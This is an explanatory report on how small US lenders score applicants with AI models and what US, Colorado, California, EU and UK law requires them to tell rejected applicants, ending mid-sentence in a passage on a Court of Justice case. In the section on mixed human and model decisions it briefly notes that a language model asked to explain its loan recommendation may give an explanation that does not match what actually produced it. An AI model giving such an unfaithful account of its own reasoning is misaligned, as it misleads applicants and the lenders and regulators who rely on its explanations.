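# Explainability and fairness in AI-assisted lending at small firms

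## How lenders score applicants, and what counts as a small firm

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay, based on what the lender knows about them. Lenders have used statistical models for this since the mid-twentieth century. Many now use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past loans rather than following rules written by hand. AI-assisted lending ranges from models that make the decision alone to models that only give a loan officer a number or a summary.

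Whatever model a lender uses, it must be able to say why it refused an applicant (explainability), and it must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex (fairness). People in the industry often claim that the most accurate models are too complex to explain. If so, a small lender with few specialists would have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the models work and who runs them.

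### From application to price

When someone applies for a $15,000 car loan at a credit union, a lender owned by its members, the credit union buys a credit report (a credit bureau's record of the person's debts and missed payments) and asks for proof of income. It may also ask to see the applicant's bank transactions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit office, lists credit reports, financial statements and transaction history among the data that AI credit models use, and says that rent and utility payments can be used when an applicant has no credit score. *Innovation at the Speed of Markets* (Billingsley, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, says that some banks already combine AI with cash-flow data to lend to people whom older methods would exclude.

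Software then reduces these records to factors. Suppose the credit union uses only three: the applicant is using 60% of the available card limits, has missed one payment in two years, and has held the same job for three years. A model uses these factors to estimate the applicant's probability of default, say 14%. "Default" has a fixed meaning, such as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years.

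The lender compares the applicant's estimated probability of default with a cut-off based on expected profit and loss. Suppose a credit union earns $900 after costs on a repaid car loan and loses $8,100 on a default, after selling the car. It breaks even when (1 − p) × 900 = p × 8,100, where p is the probability of default. This gives a cut-off of 10%, so the credit union declines an applicant whose estimated probability is higher. The refusal is an adverse action, which a US lender must notify the applicant about.

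A second applicant has the same data but no missed payment, and a 7% predicted chance of default. The credit union approves the loan and expects to lose about $560 on it (7% of $8,100), which it has to recover through the interest rate. For an applicant at 2%, the expected loss is about $160, so the credit union can offer a lower rate. The interest rate and the approval cut-off depend on each other, since a lender that charges more can bear more defaults. Many lenders also have a loan officer decide on applicants whose scores fall in a middle band.

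### The models, from simple to complex

The oldest kind still in wide use is the scorecard, a table that gives points for each factor. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with the cut-off. Behind most scorecards stands a logistic regression, whose formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a factor and each b is a weight. A computer picks the weights that make the predictions fit past loans as closely as possible. With made-up weights, the car-loan model might be z = −3.5 + 2 × (share of card limits in use) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in job). The first applicant has z = −3.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −1.8, which gives p = 14%. Without the missed payment, z falls to −2.6 and p to 7%.

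The lender turns this into a scorecard by rescaling z so that a fixed number of points, often 20, doubles the odds of repayment. A missed payment then lowers the score by 23 points. If the scale starts at 500, the first applicant has 552 points, the second has 575, and the cut-off is about 563. Anyone can check the result by adding up the points, and can see that the missed payment alone made the difference between the two applicants.

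Gradient-boosted trees keep the formula for p but replace the sum inside z. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant uses more than half of the card limits and, if so, whether there is a missed payment. Each path through the tree ends in a number to add to z. The training program builds one small tree, then a second to correct the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The missed payment might now add 1.1 to z for someone close to the card limits and 0.2 for someone with plenty of room. A plain logistic regression cannot capture that difference unless a person adds a term for it.

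A neural network passes the factors through layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, so a missed payment may affect the prediction through thousands of weights. Networks work best on raw data such as a long sequence of bank transactions. On an ordinary table of applicant data, boosted trees usually do as well or better, so they are the complex model a small lender is most likely to encounter.

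Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on text. A lender can use one to extract the income figure from a tax return, summarise an applicant's finances for a loan officer, or recommend a decision. If the model only reads documents and misreads a monthly income of $4,800 as $8,400, even a transparent scorecard will produce a wrong score. If the model recommends the decision, the lender has no fixed weights for each factor to inspect, and a change in the wording of the file may change the recommendation.

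Banks have mostly limited generative AI to reading documents. Financial institutions told GAO that they were more cautious with tasks that need high reliability or explainability. By March 2026, according to Billingsley, banks were testing or using generative AI to summarise loan applicants' financial information, a task already close to the lending decision. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm note, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found most uses of generative AI in productivity and customer service. The agency added that banks may consider extending it to material financial decisions.

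### How lenders measure accuracy

The usual measure of a credit model is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose five people borrowed. Two defaulted, and the model had estimated their risk of default at 30% and 12%. The other three repaid, and their estimates were 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The model ranked the 30% defaulter as riskier than all three repayers and the 12% defaulter as riskier than two of them, so it ordered five of the six pairs correctly. The AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is 5/6, or about 0.83.

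The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks applicants, so halving every predicted default risk would leave it at 0.83, even though the lender would approve too many people and charge them too little. Calculating it also requires knowing who repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it turned away. When there are few defaults, as is often the case at small lenders, one prediction can change the AUC a lot. If the model had given the second defaulter 21% instead of 12%, the AUC would have been a perfect 1.

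### What makes a model opaque

GAO defines explainability as the ability to understand how and why an AI system produces its decisions, predictions or recommendations. US regulators told GAO that limited explainability can keep a lender from knowing whether a model is sound, hinder independent audits and make it harder to comply with the law. People tend to call any such model a "black box", a term that covers several largely unrelated problems.

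One difficulty in explaining decisions is that factors can interact. In the logistic regression above, a missed payment adds 0.8 to z for everybody, so a loan officer can state its effect without knowing anything else about the applicant. In the boosted trees, the effect depends on the card balances and perhaps ten other factors, so there is no single effect to report. A developer can address this mathematically, either by limiting which factors may interact or by computing afterward how much each factor contributed to a particular decision.

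A model can also be hard to understand because it has too many inputs. Nobody can take in a logistic regression with 600 factors, even though it has no interactions. Near-duplicate factors make this worse. If the inputs include last month's balance, the three-month average and the yearly peak, the model may spread one cause over three small weights, each of which looks unimportant. The solution is to drop or group factors.

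A model can also be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret. Even a ten-line scorecard is opaque to a lender if the vendor refuses to show it. The lender can learn something by submitting invented applicants and watching how the scores change, but it needs a better contract or another vendor. Disclosure does not solve the other two problems. For example, a lender that receives all 500 trees in a vendor's model still cannot make sense of them.

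### The small lenders

Most US lenders are small. Community banks, which are locally focused and mostly small, made up 90% (about 3,900) of the 4,336 insured banks and savings institutions at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*. Mergers keep reducing the total, and by the second quarter of 2026 the FDIC (2026) had 4,238 insured institutions reporting. Credit unions are about as numerous. The *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary* (2026) from NCUA, the federal agency that supervises them, reports 4,250 in March 2026, of which only 748 had more than $500 million in assets.

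The best source on the banks is the annual survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state regulators. CSBS (2025) covers 268 banks, all with less than $10 billion in assets, the usual ceiling for a community bank. Participation was voluntary, so the percentages are a rough guide. About 69% of the banks had between $100 million and $1 billion in assets, and 57% had five branches or fewer.

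The average outstanding loan at a credit union was $19,557 in March 2026, so a credit union with $100 million in loans of that size has about 5,100 of them. The delinquency rate across all credit unions was 0.85%. If the same share of this lender's loans were delinquent, it would have about 43 examples of delinquency to learn from. That is enough to roughly check a simple scorecard, but very little for training a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

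Specialists are scarce too. Central Bank in Provo, Utah, told CSBS that its compliance staff was four full-time people and one part-timer. Of the surveyed banks, 41% said that attracting and keeping competent technology staff would make new technology hard to adopt over the next five years.

So small lenders mostly buy their scoring tools. The simplest is a ready-made credit score, which arrives with the credit report. Loan-processing software may include scoring rules, and specialist firms sell complete underwriting models. Many banks rely on their core provider, the company that runs their accounts and ledgers (Fiserv and Jack Henry are two large ones). In the 2025 survey, 68% relied on the core provider alone for digital banking and were not looking for other partners. Only 10% had a relationship with a financial technology firm for originating and underwriting loans. That share may well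 grow. In Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026), a consultancy's poll of community banks, almost 60% called such partnerships a current priority, though some of these banks may never sign a contract.

Unlike small banks and credit unions, young online lenders usually take no insured deposits, so FDIC and NCUA figures exclude them, and their numbers and loan volumes are harder to determine. They tend to hire data scientists early, build their own models and raise the money they lend from investors or a partner bank. They have little repayment history, since a firm that has lent for two years has not yet seen how its five-year loans end. Some are also vendors to other small lenders, licensing their models to banks and credit unions.

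### How many small lenders use AI to decide on credit

The American Bankers Association's *ABA survey* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that most banks see doing nothing with AI as the greatest risk, though many are cautious about adopting it. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53% of respondents were piloting AI or making limited use of it in specific functions.

The 53% figure covers every use of AI, so a bank whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that scores applicants with boosted trees. The nearest official figure for lending is from the year before, when about one in eight community banks offered automated loan underwriting and three quarters neither offered it nor planned to within twelve months. That figure doesn't directly measure AI use either, because automated underwriting can rely on a few fixed rules without any AI.

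The evidence for credit unions is thinner but points the same way. In *AI in Credit Unions*, Meyer and Wright analysed an early 2026 survey of 78 credit unions for a trade association. Lending and underwriting ranked last among the top uses of AI, with a value of 3 against 10 for internal productivity. The chart gives no unit for these values, so only the ranking is reliable. Credit unions get most of their AI from vendors, and 52% of respondents named a lack of expertise or resources as a barrier.

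AI in credit decisions is therefore probably still a minority practice among small lenders, and much rarer than the 53% suggests. How rare depends partly on how AI is defined. GAO points out that some decades-old regression techniques could arguably count as AI, so two banks with the same scorecard could honestly give opposite answers to a survey. A bank may also unknowingly use machine learning in a product it bought.

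### The small firm as borrower

A small firm can also be the loan applicant. The pipeline is the same, but the file is messier, with tax returns, financial statements, local market conditions, and often the owner's personal credit report. A business applicant's right to an explanation also differs from a consumer's.

The two kinds of small firm often do business with each other. About two thirds of the banks in the 2025 survey offered loans through federal Small Business Administration programmes, and 59% named another community bank as their main competitor for small-business loans. Lloyd Hamm Jr. of River Run Bancorp, a small banking group in Massachusetts, told CSBS that the group carries out thousands of commercial credit reviews a year. He thought AI could do 80% to 90% of that work and leave the credit analyst to check the result.

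## What US law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate. In 1976 Congress added a right to know the reasons for a refusal. A lender that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide a bad one, and applicants who know the reasons can correct an error or address a weakness in their application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the duty in Regulation B and its official comments. The notice rules have no separate provisions for AI, so lenders that use boosted trees have to work with wording that regulators wrote with scorecards and loan officers in mind.

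### When a lender owes a notice

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. Closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing a higher limit also counts. A change that affects nearly every account of the same type does not count, and neither does action against a borrower who has fallen behind on the account. If an applicant requests $15,000 and accepts the credit union's offer of $10,000 instead, the credit union has not taken adverse action.

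The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on notices, sets the deadlines. A lender has 30 days to send its answer after receiving a completed application, meaning one with all the information it normally considers. A credit union that gets the last pay slip on March 3 must therefore answer by April 2. A lender also has 30 days to send notice after adverse action on an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't take up.

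A consumer's adverse action notice must be in writing. It states what the lender did, gives the lender's name and address, recites the ban on discrimination and names the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also either give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. If it leaves out the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Leaving them out saves work, since many people never ask, but the lender may have to explain a decision months later, when it may have updated the model. It therefore needs to keep the applicant's data and a record of which model version it used.

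Many online lenders let people check what they might qualify for before applying. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that evaluates someone's information at this stage, decides against them and tells them so has denied an application, and can owe them a notice.

### What counts as a reason

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the rejection. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the comments, the reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

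The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding "too short". In the earlier car-loan example, a lawful notice could give just two reasons, "proportion of card limits in use" and "missed payments". The credit union would not have to state the actual proportion, the estimated risk of default or the cut-off. It also would not have to say that it would have approved the loan if not for the missed payment.

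US law requires a lender to produce a short, true list of the factors that weighed most in each refusal. This duty is much narrower than the word "explainability" suggests, because nobody outside the firm has to be able to understand the model. A lender can get the list from a scorecard with almost no extra work, but with a complex model it is hard to know whether the list is true.

### Two ways to pick the reasons from one scorecard

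Even with a scorecard, a lender needs a point of comparison to determine which factors "weighed most". The comments describe two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. In both methods, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

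Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a cut-off of 112 points. An applicant with 70 points is refused.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Card utilisation | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Length of history | 25 | 28 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
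| Total | 70 | 115 | 45 | 152 | 82 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method yields card utilisation and recent inquiries (other lenders' checks of the applicant's credit report). The second yields payment history and card utilisation. Both notices comply with Regulation B, although they give different pairs of reasons for the same refusal.

The two notices differ mostly because of payment history. Applicants who barely passed averaged 30 points for it, against 50 for all applicants, so this applicant's weak history is close to the first average but well below the second. The first notice shows where the applicant fell short of people who were just approved, and the second shows where the applicant was weaker than most who apply.

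Neither list gives the applicant a practical way to get approved. If utilisation and inquiries matched the average among those who barely passed, the score would rise 32 points to 102, still below the cut-off. If payment history and utilisation matched the average among all applicants, the score would rise 53 points to 123, enough for approval, but a record of missed payments takes years to repair.

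Listing all four factors would avoid the choice, but it would also present length of history as a principal reason, even though that factor explains only 3 points of the 45-point shortfall under the first method. A lender whose model uses 30 factors could not list them all.

The comments also allow any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these. This test is hard to apply to boosted trees, which assign no fixed points to a factor. The lender first has to work out how much each factor contributed to the prediction, for instance with Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. It can then choose either comparison group. But it has no scorecard points to check the results against, so it is unclear what "substantially similar" means.

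### Odd factors, mixed decisions and automatic denials

Some factors predict default even though an applicant would see no connection. The comments use the age of a car as an example. If it was a principal reason for the rejection, the lender must name it in the notice, "even if the relationship of that factor to predicting creditworthiness may not be clear", and must not substitute a more respectable reason, such as income. Machine learning is likely to produce more such cases, because models are trained to use whatever correlates with repayment. If a model lowers an applicant's score for applying at three in the morning, and that was a principal reason for the rejection, the lender must list the time of application in the notice. A lender that does not want to disclose a factor can remove it from the model.

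Near-duplicate factors can hide a main reason for a rejection. If a model spreads the effect of card debt over three measures of the balance, each may rank fifth or lower, so a list of the top four factors leaves out card debt even though the three measures together counted most against the applicant. The comments contain no rule on grouping factors, but treating the three as one reason seems more accurate than leaving them all out.

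For decisions that combine a score with human judgment, the source of the reasons depends on where the applicant failed. Imagine a credit union that declines anyone below 540 points, normally approves anyone above 580, and has a loan officer look at those in between:

- At 530 points, the score alone sinks the application, and the reasons must come from the scored factors.
- At 590, the applicant passes, but the officer sees repeated overdrafts on the bank statements and refuses. The reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if some of the same factors are also in the score.
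- At 552, the officer reviews the file and refuses. The reasons must come from both the score and the review, still with no more than about four in total.

A large language model that recommends a decision is hard to classify under these rules. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person "actually reviewed". An officer who reads the file and agrees with the model can give those reasons honestly. If the officer reads only the recommendation, they haven't reviewed any factors in the record, and the lender would presumably have to treat the model as part of the system and find out what drove its recommendation. The lender could ask the model to explain the recommendation, but the explanation may not match what produced it.

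Many lenders automatically deny applicants for certain reasons, such as a recent bankruptcy, regardless of the rest of the file. If that rule decided the case, the lender must disclose the bankruptcy as the reason. Listing weak scoring factors instead would be false, even if the applicant scored very poorly on them. Similarly, if an application was incomplete but the lender had enough data to decide and denied it based on that data, the lender cannot give the missing documents as the reason.

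### The two withdrawn circulars on complex models

Between 2022 and 2025 lenders also had direct guidance on AI. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if this left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend a bad notice by arguing that its technology was opaque or that it did not understand the technology. The bureau also said that lenders had to validate post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output, because they only approximate the model. It warned that validation might not be possible for less interpretable models.

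The sample notices in Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders not to tick the closest one if it failed to describe the actual reason. If a card company cut a customer's limit because of what the customer bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the company would have to name the behaviour that counted against the customer.

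The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025 as part of a mass withdrawal of guidance documents, but the text of Regulation B that they interpreted is still in force. A lender must still give specific principal reasons, taken from the factors actually scored, and the regulation makes no exception for complicated models. Under the appendix with the sample forms, ticking the closest available reason is still not enough. The bureau's 2026 amendment to Regulation B on disparate impact (neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group) did not change the notice rules.

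The withdrawal removed the express warning about post-hoc explanations and reopened an argument about how much detail a lender must give. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is like "length of residence", a factor it may name without elaboration. The counterargument is that if a model scored casino spending separately, "purchasing history" does not describe the factor actually scored. The counterargument fits the comments better, but a court might disagree. A lender's exposure does not depend entirely on enforcement by the bureau, because ECOA lets rejected applicants sue for their losses and, against private lenders, for up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case.

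### What the credit reporting law adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires disclosures that help applicants find errors in their credit data. If a refusal rests even partly on a credit report, the lender must tell the applicant and name the credit bureau that supplied it. The lender must also explain in the notice that the bureau did not make the decision, and that the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

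Lenders can easily confuse these key factors, which explain the credit score the lender bought, with the principal reasons under ECOA, which explain the lender's decision on the whole application. Someone might have a score of 640, held down by high card balances and a short credit history, but be refused mainly for having changed jobs a month ago. The notice then has to include both the key factors and the principal reasons. The CFPB states that neither giving the key factors nor disclosing the use of a credit report satisfies ECOA. If the lender refused because of delinquent debts on the report, it has to name those debts as a reason.

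Small lenders that rely heavily on a ready-made score risk giving inaccurate reasons for a rejection, because they may be tempted to copy the key factors listed on the credit report into the notice. Those factors may be accurate if the lender decided on the score alone, but not if income, job history or bank transactions also affected the decision.

FCRA also covers some approved applicants. A borrower who gets materially worse terms than many others because of a credit report is generally entitled to a risk-based pricing notice, or a credit score disclosure in its place. ECOA does not require a notice in this situation if the borrower accepts the lender's offer.

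### Business applicants and very small lenders

Businesses also have a right to the reasons for a rejection, but those with more than $1 million in gross revenue in the previous fiscal year must request them.

A bakery with $600,000 in revenue gets nearly the same treatment as a consumer. The lender must still notify it of the decision within 30 days and either give reasons for a refusal or disclose the right to them. But the lender may announce the refusal orally, and it may disclose the right to reasons on the application form instead of after the refusal. An owner who learned of the right from the form may well have forgotten it by the time the refusal comes. If the application was made entirely by telephone, the lender may also disclose the right orally.

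A lender must tell a builder with $3 million in revenue its decision within a reasonable time, orally or in writing, but has to give written reasons only if the builder asks for them in writing within 60 days. The same rule covers trade credit, such as a supplier's financing of inventory, whatever the size of the business. Start-ups fall under the rule for small businesses, and a lender may rely on what an applicant says about its revenue. A lender may also follow the consumer rules for every business applicant, which could well be simpler for a small bank than running three procedures.

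If the lender has to give reasons, it must still tell both the bakery and the builder which factors actually decided their applications. Because business files are messier, many of these decisions will have reasons from both the model and the loan officer.

The smallest lenders have one real concession. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year, or about three a week, can satisfy all the notice requirements orally, including the statement of reasons. It still has to know its reasons. A credit union with 5,100 loans on its books will be far above the limit, and a lender below it has little use for a machine-learning model.

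A lender may also have another firm send its notices, as many do when applications come through an online marketplace. The lender is not liable for that firm's mistakes if the lender gave it accurate information in time and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This does not protect a lender that never knew the right reasons because its vendor wouldn't reveal them.

### Colorado's new law

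The most detailed state law on automated lending decisions, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in May 2026. It replaced a broader 2024 AI act, which never came into force, with rules on automated decision-making technology.

The broad definition covers technology that processes personal data and computes a score, prediction, recommendation or similar output that someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual. The act applies when the output "materially influences" a decision on lending or another listed subject, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An ordinary scorecard appears to qualify, so a lender can't avoid the act just by choosing a simple model. The act doesn't cover a chatbot that only summarises a file for a loan officer, but it can cover one that recommends a decision.

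A lender within the act's scope has four main duties towards applicants:

- Before using the technology, it must give notice that it does so. A prominent public notice near the point of application is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data used.
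- On request, it must explain how applicants can obtain their data and correct factual errors. They have no right to have a score or prediction corrected.
- It must offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer has to be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

Requiring human review goes well beyond federal law, under which a lender must give a rejected applicant reasons but need not reconsider the decision. Human review may also be the most expensive duty for a bank with a handful of compliance staff, although the meaning of "commercially reasonable" is open to argument. The act helps small lenders deal with their vendors by requiring a developer to supply the information that a lender reasonably needs for its disclosures and to tell the lender if it withholds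 anything.

The Colorado duties apply to organisations of any size, including small lenders and nonprofits, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), which compares the Colorado and California rules for an audience of privacy professionals. The act protects individuals, so a small company that applies for a loan in its own name apparently gets none of these rights.

Banks are not exempt either. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), their new duties include showing customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. A lender need not send a separate Colorado notice if its federal adverse action notice also meets Colorado's requirements, which in practice means adding information to the federal notice.

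How much Colorado requires a lender to add to the federal ECOA notice depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by January 1. The Colorado Department of Law published a draft in August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). In one of its examples, a creditor that refuses a personal loan and sends a proper ECOA notice would need to add only instructions for getting details of the system and its data, and for using the rights to correction and human review. A bank that sends a delinquent card debt to collections on a model's recommendation sends no ECOA notice, so it would owe the full Colorado disclosure. In its *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules 9.4.2026* (2026), the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, welcomed the clear standard for when a federal notice suffices.

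The federal and Colorado deadlines do not always match. Under the August draft, a federal notice is acceptable only if the lender sends it within 30 days of the decision, but Regulation B allows 90 days after a counteroffer that the applicant ignores. A lender that uses all 90 days could comply with federal law but violate Colorado's if the counteroffer counts as an adverse decision there.

When no federal notice replaces the state disclosure, the August draft of the proposed state rule would require more than the CFPB ever did. The lender would have to disclose any score that was a principal reason, along with the personal data behind it. A lender that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the technology's influence would be in violation. This second requirement is close to the CFPB's position in Circular 2022-03.

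The attorney general's office revised the draft on October 6, and business groups objected again. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticised a new presumption about loan officers and other human decision-makers. If the person saw the system's output and the decision agreed with it, the draft presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The lender can rebut this, for example by showing that the person independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption still applies to an officer who reaches the same answer independently. The objection is fair for small lenders, where an officer often knows the file, but without some presumption any lender could avoid the act by having an employee approve every model output.

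Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and other business groups complained at the October 26 public hearing about conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare. The attorney general had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind anyone.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and applicants cannot sue under the act. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, a lender that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the extra work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. A small lender acting in good faith therefore seems unlikely to be the first target.

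A lawsuit could still delay these requirements. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier act, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a law firm note, gives January 1 as the starting date unless the case postpones it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of the suit. But the October draft of the rules kept the January date, and Zweifel-Keegan still treated it as the deadline in late November, so a lender that stopped preparing because of the lawsuit would be taking a risk.

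### California's rules and the gap for financial data

California's regulations on automated decisions, which cover lending, start to apply on the same day. As written, they are stronger in some respects. A business must tell people before it uses an automated system on them and explain afterwards how the system arrived at its output. It must generally also let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human with the power to overturn it.

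Few small lenders will have to do any of this for an ordinary consumer loan. The rules are part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which, according to Zweifel-Keegan, does not apply to a business that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and gets no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules also cover only technology that replaces human decision-making entirely or nearly so. They do not apply if a loan officer understands the score, weighs it with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise.

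California's privacy act also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, and most uses of credit reports under FCRA. Together, these exemptions exclude most of the information in a consumer's loan application from the act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers data that California exempts.

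The exemption is narrower for business credit. The federal privacy law protects only people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes, so information that a sole proprietor supplies for a business loan can fall outside it and under California's rules instead. If a large online lender refuses that loan with no human involved, the owner may be able to use state law to demand an explanation of the system's output, which a person refused a car loan could not do.

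## The right to an explanation in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, an applicant can ask how an automated system reached its result, present their case to a person and contest the decision, so the explanation has to give them enough information to challenge it. Applicants usually have to request the explanation, and until November 2026 the right mostly covered decisions made without human involvement. A US lender must give a rejected applicant its principal reasons but need not discuss them.

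Most of the case law concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. A new consumer credit directive and the AI Act add duties for lenders. The United Kingdom has rewritten the version of the GDPR it kept after leaving the EU.

### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express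 a view and contest the decision.

Applicants need to understand a decision to contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information. On request, the lender must confirm that it made an automated decision and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. It normally has one month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require lenders to give similar information in advance.

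These rights are narrower than the American ones when a person makes the decision. Under ECOA, the applicant with 552 points, whom a loan officer refused after reviewing the file, is entitled to reasons. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to that refusal because the officer made the decision. The applicant can get a copy of their data but has no clear right to the logic behind the score. The officer must have real influence on the result, so a lender can't escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal.

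The GDPR also protects only individuals. A sole trader who applies for a business loan has these rights, but a limited company does not.

### When a bought score is itself the decision

Small lenders often buy the score that decides an application. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and added that its customers made the decisions.

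The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ appealed. The court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether a bureau makes an automated decision just by calculating a score, if a lender then "draws strongly" on that score.

The CJEU answered yes, reading "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low.

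The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The lender would owe one but could not give it, because lenders, including many small ones, generally do not know how the bureau calculated the score.

The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". Suppose that 200 applicants a year fall below a lender's cut-off for the score it buys. If its loan officers approve only four of them, the score plainly determines the outcome of those applications. If the officers approve 80 after looking at income and bank statements, the bureau has a fair argument that it supplied only one input.

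The ruling relieves small lenders of part of the burden, because the bureau now has to explain its own score to the applicant. The duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the bureau "rather than just on the lender", as Boardman wrote in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a law firm note. If the lender's software refuses everyone below the cut-off without human involvement, the lender has also taken an automated decision and must be able to explain the cut-off and anything else it considered.

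An Austrian case shows that a regulator can issue orders to the buyer of a credit score as well as to the bureau that produced it. An energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, had automatically rejected a customer because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. In September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the Austrian data protection authority found the bureau's automated scoring unlawful. It restricted the processing immediately and ordered both companies to make disclosures.

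The Austrian decision also suggests that a lender that depends on one bureau could have to stop using its scores for automatic refusals. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a bureau whose scores determine the outcome of applications needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22, even if it explains its scores well. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring provided a valid exception, and the CJEU left that court to decide.

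### What explanation the applicant can demand

The SCHUFA judgment established who can owe an explanation but barely covered what it must contain. The CJEU addressed that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

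An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, on the ground that the firm had already done its duty. CK went to a second court, which asked an expert what the firm should hand over. The expert wanted CK to receive four things:

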